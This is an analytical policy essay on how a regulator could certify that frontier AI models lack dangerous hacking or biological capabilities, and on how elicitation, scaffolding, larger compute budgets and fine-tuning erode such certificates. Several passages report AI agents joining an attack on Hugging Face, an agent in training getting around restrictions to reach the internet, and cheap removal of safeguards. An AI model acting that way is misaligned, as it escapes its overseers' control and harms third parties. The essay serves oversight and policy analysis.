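The argument starts with the easiest ways to cause serious harm. For example, someone without technical skills might use a model to find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice could. If the model cannot help with that, it probably cannot help with anything harder.

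The developer then chooses exercises that stand in for the real task and sets a pass mark based on how novices and apprentices do without the model. Finally, testers try to get the model above the pass mark, using tools, scaffolding and fine-tuning in the most demanding version of the test. They stop only when further effort brings little improvement and they know of no other method likely to help much.

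Each step depends on an assumption, such as that the exercises resemble real attacks or that the testers tried hard enough. Goemans and colleagues state these assumptions in the argument and list "defeaters", facts that would undermine it. For example, a developer might choose exercises that its model happens to be bad at, or a hostile state might have a private collection of software flaws that lets it train the model better than the testers could. The template addresses such dangers partly by setting the pass mark low enough that a model could do somewhat better in the real world than in the test and still be safe. It includes no tests for entirely new kinds of attack and relies on monitoring after release to catch them.

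An inability argument is a good reply to Barnett and Thiergart's complaint that a failed test is weak evidence on its own. It adds reasons to think that the test was fair and that the model is far from the threshold, and critics can dispute each reason separately. But it supports a more modest certificate. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) argues that developers should publish their results as lower bounds, with the test conditions. *Frontier Lag* (2026) similarly says that a claim about a model's abilities without those conditions is "really just a claim about a testing configuration". A careful certificate would therefore list the tasks, the number of attempts, the token budget and the testers' access.

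The best worked example is OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, its 2025 open-weight model. Before release, Wallace and colleagues tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. They imagined an attacker with expert staff and millions of dollars' worth of computing, trained the model to stop refusing, and then trained it on biology and hacking.

The hacking results were reassuring because the altered model scored below o3, an earlier OpenAI model that the company had already judged to be below its danger threshold. On simulated networks, neither model solved anything unless the testers gave it hints. Other ways of drawing out the altered model's hacking ability added no more than four percentage points to its score. Wallace and colleagues estimated from its scores that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of a set of professional-level hacking challenges.

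The margin was smaller in biology, where the altered model did worse than o3 on all but one of OpenAI's own tests but about equally well in tests by the non-profit SecureBio. Wallace and colleagues also listed reasons why they might have underestimated the model, including small training sets, simple scaffolding and the possibility that someone could restore the biological material that OpenAI had filtered out. Many of the hacking failures came from poor time management or giving up too soon. Better scaffolding, including scaffolding that people build after the test, might partly correct these problems.

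A custodian could save work by reserving intensive testing for doubtful cases. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's policy of running simple tests first, and using fine-tuning and other intensive methods only if these tests "cannot rule out" a hazardous capability. This is safe only if the simple tests leave a wide margin for error. Otherwise, a low score like GPT-4 Turbo's 5% would end the inquiry too early.

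### Close to the threshold

The inability argument depends on a model being well below the threshold, and frontier models get closer to it as they improve. OpenAI could compare gpt-oss with o3, a stronger model that it already considered safe enough, but the developer of the most capable model of its time has no stronger model to use for comparison. Testing the easiest kind of harm first also stops helping, because a model near the threshold can do many of the easy tasks. Testers then have to argue that it would fail at the hard ones, which are expensive to build and run.

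Some hacking tests are already too easy to show the limits of the best models. In May 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded nearly every time on the longest tasks in its main hacking suite, even when limited to 2.5 million tokens. The longest task would take a person 12 hours, so the institute could not tell how much further the models' abilities went. According to McFadyen and colleagues, a later version of Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated network attacks from start to finish. An inability argument for models like these would need much harder tests, and its conclusion might be false.

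The custodian can respond by widening its safety margin, but it will then refuse to certify some models that lack the capability. Suppose the law defines autonomous hacking as completing an attack that would take a skilled person 40 hours. In AISI's tests, a larger budget alone let models complete tasks six or seven times as long. If the custodian wants a sevenfold margin against methods its testers have not tried, it can certify only models that cannot complete tasks longer than about six hours in its tests. A model that can handle only 30-minute tasks would pass easily, but one that can handle 14-hour tasks, AISI's estimate for the best current models, would be refused even if no one could ever get it to complete a 40-hour attack.

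## How much more can a model do after it has been tested?

After testing, a model's parameters stay the same unless someone trains it further. But people keep finding better ways to use the model, and cheaper computing lets them run it for longer. The second step of the objection is that these gains, if large enough, can carry a model past a danger threshold after the custodian has cleared it.

### Gains measured in training compute

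*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviews techniques that improve a finished model. Some draw out ability the model already has. Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduces mistakes on long problems, and a model that writes 100 answers may produce a good one that another program can pick out. Others give the model something it lacked, such as a calculator or a search engine. The review also covers scaffolding and fine-tuning.

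To compare these techniques, Davidson and colleagues asked how much extra training compute would have brought the same improvement. If a model trained with compute C scores as well on a test with the technique as a model trained with compute C′ scores without it, the technique's "compute-equivalent gain" is C′/C. In one experiment, a model with 6 billion parameters wrote 100 answers to each maths problem, and a specially trained copy chose the best. Together they beat a model with 175 billion parameters that had taken about 26 times as much compute to train, so the gain was more than 26.

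| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of the original | Cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times higher |
| Teaching the model to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | Over 20 on facts, maths and dates | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Scaffolding that explores and revises several solutions | Over 10 on a programming test | None | About 80 times higher |
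| Choosing the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on a maths test | 0.05% | 200 times higher |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific papers | About 5 on science, over 67 on harder maths | 10% | Unchanged |

Most of the estimated gains were above 5, and many were above 20. The extra training usually cost less than 1% of the original run, so improving a frontier model was affordable for people who could never have paid to train one.

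The individual figures are unreliable. Davidson and colleagues took them from other researchers' papers, which may have used tests that overstated the new technique's benefits. A figure can also be high only because extra training compute does little to improve scores on a particular test. One of their estimates was 1.2 million, and they thought some of the figures in that set were implausibly high. They also expected diminishing returns from combining techniques. The measure doesn't work at all for many agents, because no amount of training would let a model without tools browse the web or run code. This is a serious gap because so many of the abilities a custodian worries about now depend on agents.

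### Better scaffolding

Recent studies disagree about how much scaffolding still adds. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models with three scaffolds on general-assistant tasks that involve web browsing, reading files and reasoning in several steps. On the harder tasks, the choice of scaffold changed Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy by 28 percentage points, or by 14 if attempts spoiled by a software fault count as failures. Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds, but the results did not support this.

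METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared its own general-purpose scaffolds with the products that Anthropic and OpenAI had developed for their own models (*Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex*, 2026). The specialised products made no significant difference to how well Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5 performed on long software tasks. One possible reason is that companies design these products for work alongside a person, whereas the models in the test worked alone.

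Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed data from a public leaderboard covering 18 models and found that, in the strongest cases, switching from a general scaffold to a specialised one gave the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the price. But on the tasks Starace used, a similar switch helped some models and hurt others. A custodian therefore can't try a new scaffold on one model and assume the rest will gain as much.

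### More computation and more attempts

For hacking, the simplest way to get more out of a finished model is to let it run longer. The AI Security Institute (AISI) found that success on its hacking tasks rises roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling adds about the same number of percentage points. In simulated attacks on whole networks, AISI improved results by up to 59% by raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens. This took no particular technical skill, and AISI expects further gains beyond 100 million.

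A certificate can therefore go out of date even if nobody invents anything. If the price of running a model halves, an attacker with a fixed sum can afford twice as many tokens. In AISI's earlier example, where a larger budget raises success from 5% to 30%, each doubling adds about five percentage points. Newer models also make better use of large budgets. AISI estimates that over the past year, the length of hacking task that frontier models can complete has grown about 60% faster with a budget of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million.

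Other skills benefit less from extra computation. McFadyen and colleagues raised token budgets well above the usual level and gained about 12 percentage points on a set of very hard maths problems, but only 0.3 points on a software engineering test that already had a large budget. AISI thinks extra computation helps most when a model can check its own work, for instance by running code. This suggests that certificates for hacking will go out of date faster than certificates for biological weapons, though neither study tested biological weapons tasks.

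A less capable model can make up for its weakness if it is cheap enough to run for longer. In *AI’s ‘middle class’ has gotten dramatically better at hacking* (Johnson, 2026), Albert Ziegler, head of AI at the security company XBOW, says that cheaper models given more time "come from behind and leapfrog" frontier models. He adds that this did not work six months earlier, because open models got lost in long tasks.

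Suppose, for illustration, that a frontier model succeeds in 60% of attempts and a cheap one in 5%, but the cheap one costs a seventieth as much per attempt. An attacker can then make 70 attempts with the cheap model for the price of one with the frontier model. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95^70, or about 97%.

That price ratio is realistic. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of a 100-million-token attempt at a simulated network attack at about $85 for Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model. The success rate is a bigger obstacle. DeepSeek V4-Pro got less far in the attack than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and itself behind the frontier. If a model always gets stuck at the same point, running it 70 times won't get it any further than running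 it once.

XBOW's claim is also more about value for money than peak ability. XBOW's *The Rise of Affordable Models* describes tests on real applications with flaws that XBOW had already found. Claude Mythos is still stronger in these tests than GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. GLM-5.2 performs more like a strong closed model from several months earlier. But an attacker who needs only one working exploit may not care which model is best. A model well behind the frontier could therefore still matter to the custodian, but the objection as stated covers only frontier models.

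### Agents working together

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes an experiment in which 45 agents, each with its own virtual computer, were given the same instruction to look for vulnerabilities in 15 open-source software projects. They could share information on a forum and review one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which findings were new and valid. Using Mythos Preview as the underlying model, the group found 266 vulnerabilities and used 27 million tokens. Agents working separately, each searching its own section of code, found 21 and used 6.5 million tokens.

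Coordination accounts for less of this difference than the totals suggest, because the group used about four times as many tokens and made roughly half of its discoveries outside the core code that the separate agents had been told to search. Within the core code, Anthropic judged that the two methods used a similar number of tokens per vulnerability. But both methods found only 12 of the same vulnerabilities, so testers who used only separate agents would have missed 254 that the same model found when its copies worked as a group.

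The search for flaws is unusually easy to divide among agents. When Anthropic had groups of agents build a computer game, where each agent's code had to fit with the others', some older models failed to combine most of their work. Some newer ones avoided the problem by sharing hardly any files. Only Claude Sonnet 5 both shared code and combined most of it. A long cyberattack, in which each step depends on earlier ones, may also benefit less from extra agents than a search for flaws.

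Copies of a model also tend to make the same choices. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their branch of the code the same name. If attackers run many copies of one model, the copies may make the same mistakes, so the 97% in the example above is probably too high.

### Further training

Fine-tuning changes the model itself, so it can do more than make better use of existing abilities. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and announced GLM-5.3 two months later. Z.ai's description of the new model, *GLM-5.3*, attributes all the improvement to post-training on the same base model. The new version more than doubled GLM-5.2's results on tests of exploiting flaws, and its hacking ability grew faster than the company had expected. The improvement was partly intended. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai let the model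 practise finding vulnerabilities, then delayed publishing the parameters by two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards.

Under the definition of a frontier run, GLM-5.3 would need its own certificate. A custodian would have more difficulty with someone who downloads a certified model like GLM-5.2 and gives it similar training in private. Few people have an AI company's staff, data and chips, so most would gain much less than Z.ai did. But a well-funded criminal group or a state might not need as large a gain as Z.ai's if the certified model was already close to the threshold.

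Removing a model's safeguards takes far less. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) puts it at a few hundred training examples and a few hundred dollars of computing. Removing safeguards adds no new ability, but it makes any ability the testers overlooked easier to use.

For open-weight models, the custodian has to consider many possible versions. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends that developers assess the range of modified models that could follow a release, including merges with other models. Nobody can test them all beforehand, so the practical substitute is to give testers full access to the original model and have them try to make it as dangerous as they can, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

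### How a certificate goes out of date

The evidence supports the second step of the objection, most strongly for hacking. A certificate that a model lacks a dangerous capability therefore applies to the model with the tools, budget and methods the testers used, and it becomes less reliable as those change. Nobody has measured how quickly this happens across many models. XBOW's account suggests that six months can make a practical difference, although part of that difference came from new models.

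If a model is closed, the custodian can require that later use stay within the conditions of the test. The developer could limit how many tokens a customer uses on one task, watch for large groups of agents working together, and control fine-tuning. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* notes that a company offering fine-tuning on its own servers can detect misuse and cut off access. Davidson and colleagues also thought that this kind of monitoring could reduce the need for other precautions. But it would involve the custodian in supervising ordinary customers, some of whom have legitimate reasons to run a model for days. Limits on customers also don't apply to internal deployment, where the developer's own staff may have no limits.

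The custodian can't enforce conditions on an open-weight model. It can declare the certificate void, but people who have downloaded the model can keep using it. Finding out late that such a model is dangerous still has some value, because software companies can repair flaws and laboratories can tighten their checks on orders.

### Retesting a catalogue of models

If new techniques make old models dangerous, the custodian could keep a copy of every certified model and repeat the tests when an important advance appeared, such as a better way to coordinate agents. This would not require inspecting training runs, which would be a poor remedy anyway, since Davidson and colleagues observed that a system for monitoring large runs would miss cheap improvements made afterwards. Gains after testing are therefore a reason for the custodian to have lasting access to finished models, but not an extra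 reason to watch how developers make them.

There is a modest precedent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* keeps a running record of the length of tasks each model can complete, covering models from as far back as 2019. METR later added tasks but kept the same method. McFadyen and colleagues likewise went back to models that had been out for up to a year and tested them with larger budgets.

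A custodian's catalogue would be more sensitive than a public record of scores. A store of every frontier model would be an obvious target for thieves, and the custodian would hold every developer's most valuable property. Developers could instead keep the copies themselves and run the tests on request, but the custodian would then have to check that they had used the right model and made a serious effort. Developers would also have to keep old models working after customers had stopped using them.

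The catalogue would need to include some models behind the frontier, because XBOW's results suggest that cheap models can become useful to attackers later. Testing a single representative model would not be enough, because Gundlach and colleagues found that the same scaffold can help some models and hurt others. The custodian could save effort by retesting only models that had come fairly close to the threshold, but the work would still grow with the catalogue.

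Retesting also works only for techniques the custodian knows about. A criminal group with a better scaffold has no reason to publish it. Even when a technique is public, the custodian will need some time to get results. A developer can restrict a closed model while waiting for those results, but for an open-weight model the custodian needs to build some protection into the original decision.

### An allowance for future gains

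The custodian could refuse a certificate to any model close enough to the threshold that likely improvements would carry it across. Davidson and colleagues call this a "safety buffer". They cite Anthropic's 2023 policy, under which a model passed a task if it succeeded in 10% of attempts, and was treated as having reached the threshold if it passed half the tasks.

Developers have not always explained how they choose such a buffer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives one developer a score of 25% for its explanation of how it allows for improvements after training. The developer mentioned a safety buffer, but gave too little detail about which improvements it had considered and whether it had forecast their effects.

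With a catalogue, the custodian could measure the allowance by using today's methods to retest models it certified a year ago and comparing the results with the original scores. If the typical model can now complete hacking tasks twice as long, a one-year certificate needs an allowance of at least a factor of two, and more if some models gained much more than that. This is better than guessing, but a sudden advance in technique could still produce a larger gain than any in the record.

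Even a reasonable allowance can lower the limit a great deal. The custodian in the earlier example draws the line at a 40-hour attack but refuses any model that can complete tasks longer than about six hours. If the sevenfold gain in task length that AISI saw from 20 times as many tokens is typical, ten times as many would make the tasks about four and a half times as long. A custodian that expects attackers to afford ten times as many tokens while the certificate lasts would therefore have to lower its limit from six hours to about 80 minutes. Some of this may be double counting, because the original margin already covers larger budgets to some extent. But with the lower limit, the custodian would refuse even a model that AISI puts at around four hours, well behind the current best.

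A wider margin also means examining more models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that by the end of 2028 there will be 45 to 148 models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and 103 to 306 trained with more than 10²⁵. If the custodian chose which models to examine by training compute, a tenfold allowance would roughly double the number. Tenfold is plausible, since many of the gains that Davidson and colleagues estimated were larger. However, the forecast dates from April 2025, and training compute is a poor guide to what a particular model can do.

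Some of the additional models would come from smaller developers behind the frontier, which weakens Anderljung and colleagues' assurance that regulation would fall on a handful of well-resourced companies. The custodian could instead examine only models whose training runs are at least a tenth the size of the largest so far, which *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* puts at 14 to 16 new models a year. This would keep the number steady, but as the largest runs grew, the custodian would stop examining models of a size it had once considered worth testing, even though people would by then know how to get more capability from them.

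The custodian can keep the allowance small for closed models by giving them short-lived certificates and retesting them often. For an open-weight model, the allowance has to cover every improvement people make to it for as long as they use it.

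## Which training runs and releases would have to be inspected, and how much work is that?

The fourth step of the objection makes every frontier model a candidate for testing. But between starting pre-training and giving customers access, a developer saves many versions of each model, uses some itself and turns others into smaller or more specialised products. The custodian has to decide which of these to inspect, and its workload depends heavily on that decision.

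### Eight places to inspect

| Point of inspection | What the custodian could miss by leaving it out |
|---|---|
| Pre-training | Early warning of a much stronger model, while there is still time to prepare tests |
| Reinforcement learning | Skills the model gains at this stage, and damage it does while practising with tools |
| Intermediate versions | A dangerous version that the developer keeps, or a thief copies, even if the final one is safer |
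| Smaller models trained on a larger one's output | A cheap model that has learned a listed capability without a large training run of its own |
| Fine-tuned variants | A listed capability that someone has added to a cleared model |
| Internal deployment | A dangerous model that the developer's staff use for months before release, or never release |
| Public release | Misuse by outsiders, and open-weight models that nobody can recall |
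| Models below the frontier | Cheap models that attackers can afford to run for longer |

Leaving reinforcement learning out of inspections would be particularly risky. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss helps forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training. But loss does not reflect anything the model gains from reinforcement learning. A custodian that checked only pre-training would have missed the improvement in GLM-5.3, which Z.ai attributed entirely to post-training.

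OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

Fine-tuned variants are harder to cover because there are so many. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, note that fine-tuning is cheap and that customers and other companies may fine-tune the same model many times. They recommend that regulators count only pre-training compute, partly to avoid measuring compute again for each variant. That makes sense for a rule about size, but the custodian would need another way to notice a variant trained for hacking.

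A smaller model trained on a larger one's answers has a similar advantage, because most of the expensive work went into the larger model. Outsiders may not know that a developer has used this method.

The custodian can sometimes avoid testing every model in a family separately. If its testers fine-tune the strongest model and still cannot get it to hack autonomously, a smaller model trained on its answers probably can't either. If the strongest model can hack autonomously, any of the others might too, so each needs its own test. A negative result also doesn't rule out the capability in a variant that someone later trains on new material.

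### Danger before release

Several incidents in 2026 involved models that customers could not yet use. During the attack on Hugging Face in July, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents found a message board and 700 joined the attack, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Anthropic and Meta later disclosed similar cases, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026).

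SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. But a state emergency official told a hearing in August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. The public learned the details from OpenAI and outside investigators. OpenAI, which had opposed the law, then asked California to strengthen it. According to a summary by the technology company Cobo, the request included monitoring frontier models for serious incidents during training and evaluation.

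OpenAI's work on its Astra model shows how much a developer can learn before release. On 7 August OpenAI determined that Astra might have a critical level of hacking ability. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published eleven days later, disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it did smaller tests.

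By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra met its critical threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that, with the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. That is close to the custodian's definition of autonomous hacking. If the custodian had waited for the release to inspect Astra, a developer would already have had a model with a listed capability for weeks.

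A different weakness led to a broader pause later that month. On 20 September an agent in a training run got around OpenAI's restrictions and reached the public internet, although it was supposed to use only a stored copy of the web. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that its safety argument had assumed the model could not do this. The company stopped that run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until 1 October. Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) notes that this was OpenAI's second halt in three months.

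Even without an incident, a model can exist long before its release. In *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 describes charts that Anthropic published on 4 December, which include three unreleased models from August, September and November. The November model scores well above Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model, on a measure of general capability. The charts don't establish that it has a listed capability or that many staff use it. But a custodian looking for dangerous capabilities would want to test it first, and a custodian that inspected only releases would not have seen it.

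### What an inspector would do during training

These cases call for different kinds of inspection. OpenAI had to test Astra to find out whether it could hack. Preventing the September escape would have required finding a gap in the company's network controls, which a capability evaluation might never have revealed. A custodian that wanted to prevent both problems would have to examine the developer's computer security as well as its models. This supports the objection more strongly than a long list of models does, because computer security affects all of a developer's research.

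Supervision during training also has to be continuous. OpenAI now runs detectors on the internal activity of its stronger models whenever those models use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluation. The detectors pass possible problems to more powerful automated investigators, and OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging concerning activity. If staff can't rule out a serious breach within another 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

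An outside authority could hardly watch every training run by visiting once a month. It could instead require the developer to report alerts, and check that the developer's monitoring works, perhaps by staging a harmless breach. This would be less work than watching every run, but the authority would depend on the developer to notice trouble. Before the July attack, OpenAI had not applied its monitoring to every training run in which models used tools.

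Internal deployment leaves a similar gap. SB 53 provides a channel for large frontier developers to send confidential summaries to the state of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, according to the text published by the law firm Sidley. These summaries may alert officials to a danger, but they do not give officials the model to test.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, suggests a more practical set of inspection points. OpenAI uses separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and release, and requires a review before a model moves to the next stage. A custodian could add its own tests to those reviews. It would then test a model before staff began using it widely, though a model can still do damage during research, as the July and September incidents showed.

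### Finding the runs

The custodian cannot inspect a training run before release without knowing that it exists. Training compute can help reveal runs because developers must arrange for the chips before they start. Heim and Koessler write that others can estimate this compute before training and check it afterwards without learning the developer's secrets. They calculate that one Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, can perform about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week at full speed. A 13-week run of 10²⁶ operations would therefore need about 41,000 such chips running without interruption. A developer would need fewer of the newer, faster chips, but a run of this size still requires a large installation.

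Cloud companies could probably use billing records and basic technical data to recognise large training runs and measure their compute, according to *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024). Without access to a developer's code and data, they could not check what data it used or whether it had run a particular evaluation. They may also have little independence from developers, since several leading developers own their data centres or have close partnerships with cloud companies.

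The larger difficulty is that a small training run can now produce a frontier model. Kaplan stated in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and many with considerably fewer. LessWrong forum user backslashN (2026) reported in *backslashN's Shortform* that Anthropic's Sam McCandlish had clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning.

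SB 53 sets its threshold for a frontier model at 10²⁶ operations, as did a 2023 US executive order that President Trump has revoked. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models appear to fall below that threshold. The law encourages developers to report critical safety incidents involving such models but does not require it, according to the text reproduced by Counsel Stack. A custodian that used the same threshold would miss some of the models it most needed to examine.

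backslashN thought this was bad news for most proposed international agreements that depend on checking compute, because developers outside the monitored data centres might soon be able to train dangerous models. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" does not rule out Anthropic's strongest models having used more compute. Nesov supposed that Claude Fable 5.0 might have needed 3 × 10²⁶ operations and that newer methods might cut this to a third. On those guesses, matching Fable 5.0 would still take about 10²⁶ operations. But if methods improved by the same factor again, it would take only about 3 × 10²⁵, well below the threshold.

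The custodian could use a lower threshold, such as the 10²⁵ training operations above which a model is presumed to pose a systemic risk under the European Union's AI Act. Going by the forecasts in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, that would roughly double the number of models covered. But outsiders often have to estimate training compute, and Kaplan says public estimates for Claude models have typically been too high, so fewer models may exceed either threshold than the forecasts suggest. The custodian would then have less to inspect, but partly because some of the models it worries about would fall below the threshold.

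Heim and Koessler anticipated part of this problem. They called compute an imperfect proxy for risk and wanted regulators to use it only as a first filter, then use evaluations to decide what precautions a model needs. Their proposed compute threshold could fall as training became more efficient, or rise if models of a given size proved harmless. Their advice to ignore compute used after pre-training looks weaker now that reinforcement learning adds so much capability.

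A custodian could also decide what to inspect by company. Once a developer had produced one frontier model, it would have to declare all its later training, whatever the size. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, treats which companies to cover as one of the main choices California still faces. Covering whole companies would catch successors to a frontier model that are cheap to train, but it would also include a lot of harmless research and miss a new developer until it had produced its first frontier model.

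Companies would need to keep better records for this to work. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each company log every use of its chips, including the type of work and the number of chip-hours. Dean and Larsen think logging alone would be too easy to cheat, but that additional measures could limit the error to about 6% even if companies tried hard to cheat.

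Their aim is to verify a slowdown in AI research, and an error of 6% may be acceptable for that. It is less acceptable for finding a single training run. If a developer had the equivalent of 500,000 A100s, 6% would be 30,000 chips, which could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 18 weeks at full speed. The custodian would need another method to find an undeclared run of that kind, such as sampling chips at random.

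Inspectors inside a company might notice runs that the records missed. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, describes plans to embed outside evaluators from several organisations, with access to systems and data comparable to that of the company's own risk assessment teams. Such access would make it easier to find intermediate versions and models used internally, but only at developers that let inspectors in.

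### How many models would be in test at once

The invented case has 40 frontier models a year from ten developers, more than the 14 to 16 a year that *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts within a factor of ten of the largest training run. But 40 may be too low if the custodian counts every major update. The LessWrong discussion of Anthropic's compute mentions seven Opus and Fable models from version 4.6 onwards, not counting the company's smaller models or the three unreleased ones in its charts.

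The average number of models being tested at once is the number that arrive each year multiplied by the length of each test in years (Little's law). If 40 models arrive each year and each test takes 30 days, the average is 40 × 30/365, or about 3.3. If the custodian examines ten versions of every model, 400 versions arrive each year and about 33 are being tested at once.

| What the custodian tests | Versions a year | In test at once, 7 days each | 30 days each | 90 days each |
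|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only models from the largest runs | 15 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 3.7 |
| One version of every frontier model | 40 | 0.8 | 3.3 | 9.9 |
| Each model at three stages | 120 | 2.3 | 9.9 | 30 |
| Ten versions of each model | 400 | 7.7 | 33 | 99 |

Seven days is about how long outside testers have had with some Claude models, and 30 days is close to the European code's 20 working days. Ninety days is a guess at how long a more thorough investigation might take.

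These averages understate the staff the custodian needs. Suppose one team tests one model at a time and takes 30 days. Three teams could finish only about 36 models a year, so with 40 arriving the backlog would keep growing. Four teams could keep up, but if models arrived at random times, a model would wait about two weeks on average before its test began. To cut the average wait to about a day, the custodian would need six teams, nearly twice the average of 3.3, and some would often be idle. It would need still more if competitors released their models in the same few weeks.

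If each team had ten specialists, six teams would have 60 people. The custodian would need at least 330 people to inspect 400 versions a year, before adding teams to shorten the queue. Many of them would have to be skilled hackers or biologists, whom the developers also want to hire.

Retesting old models adds to the work. If the custodian keeps two years of certified models and retests each once a year, it has 80 retests a year on top of testing the 40 new models. At 30 days per test, about ten models would be in test at once, the same number as for three-stage testing of new models. Shorter retests would reduce that number, unless a new technique required testers to start again.

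Computing costs depend mainly on how much certainty the custodian wants. At the AI Security Institute's average of about $10 an attempt, 100 attempts at each of 50 hacking tasks would cost $50,000 per model, or $2 million for 40 models. With 3,000 attempts at each task, the cost would be $60 million for 40 models and $600 million for 400 versions. These figures exclude fine-tuning and building new tests when the old ones become too easy.

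Biological tests are harder to fit into this schedule. The custodian could ask every model the same written questions within 30 days, but it could hardly repeat a laboratory trial with 153 participants for each model. It would have to save such trials for a few models and infer the other models' capabilities from quicker tests.

### A handful of firms or a large part of the industry?

In the invented case, a custodian that tests one strong version of each frontier model could cover every frontier run by dealing with about ten developers, and it might need only 60 testers. This fits Anderljung and colleagues' view that regulation would fall on a handful of well-resourced companies. Such a custodian is feasible, but it would have come too late to prevent the incidents of July and September 2026.

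Inspecting reinforcement learning and internal deployment would not increase the number of developers inspected, but the custodian would need to know much more about each one, including its experiments, computer security and use of unreleased models. Much of the developers' work in these areas has nothing to do with weapons or hacking. The 2026 incidents are good evidence that the custodian needs some of this access to police autonomous hacking. The case is weaker for biological weapons if the worry is misuse by customers, who cannot use a model before its release unless they steal it.

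The custodian would have to oversee more companies if it included fine-tuned variants and models below the frontier. Anyone who customises an open-weight model could then fall under its rules, including a hospital that adapts one to summarise patient records. Testing all these variants would be impractical, and most would be no more dangerous than the original. The custodian could leave them out if it tested the original rigorously enough and refused to clear it when the margin of safety was small. It would then deal with few companies, but it would still have to inspect much of what the leading developers do.

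## Does the power to inspect every frontier model amount to control of the field?

Someone who can only inspect a model has much less power than someone who can stop its release. The last step of the objection, that whoever must test every frontier model has power over the field, does not account for this difference. Whether that step holds depends on what else the custodian may do and how far developers will go to stay on good terms with it.

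### Five powers over a developer

| Power | What the custodian can do | What the developer remains free to do |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Require news of each model and what its developer thinks it can do | Train and release whatever it likes |
| Access | Test the model | Release it, whatever the tests find |
| Delay | Make the developer wait for a set time | Release it when the time is up |
| Approval | Forbid release until it is satisfied | Choose what to train and use it internally |
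| Command | Order the developer to change or withdraw a model, or decide whether training may start | Very little without permission |

A custodian with one of these powers normally also has those above it in the table. To test all 40 models in the invented case, it needs only access. But a certificate of absence is of little use if developers can release a model without one, so a custodian that relies on certificates also needs the power to approve releases. Its rules would block only the three models with a listed capability, but the other 37 would also have to wait for its decision.

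*Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for regulating the largest AI projects, goes further than most. It would apply approval regulation, under which a company cannot sell a new drug or airliner until a regulator has reviewed evidence that it is safe. An AI developer would need approval before starting a large training run and again before deploying the model, and monitoring would continue after deployment. This would give the regulator a say in what the field builds as well as what it sells, so the proposal belongs at the level of command. One of the five main difficulties it lists is how to filter out safe models before they enter the process, which is the problem the objection starts from.

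Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and Carson Ezell doubt that simply copying the FDA's approach would suit frontier AI. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), they argue that the regulated product is hard to define, because developers keep changing their models, whereas a drug is a fixed substance sold for stated uses. Regulators also know too little about the possible harms to estimate how likely they are, and those harms may spread well beyond the person using the model. Several companies may share the work of building, adapting and deploying a model. Carpenter and Ezell do not rule out approval regulation, but they expect regulators to need better tests and experience with other kinds of regulation.

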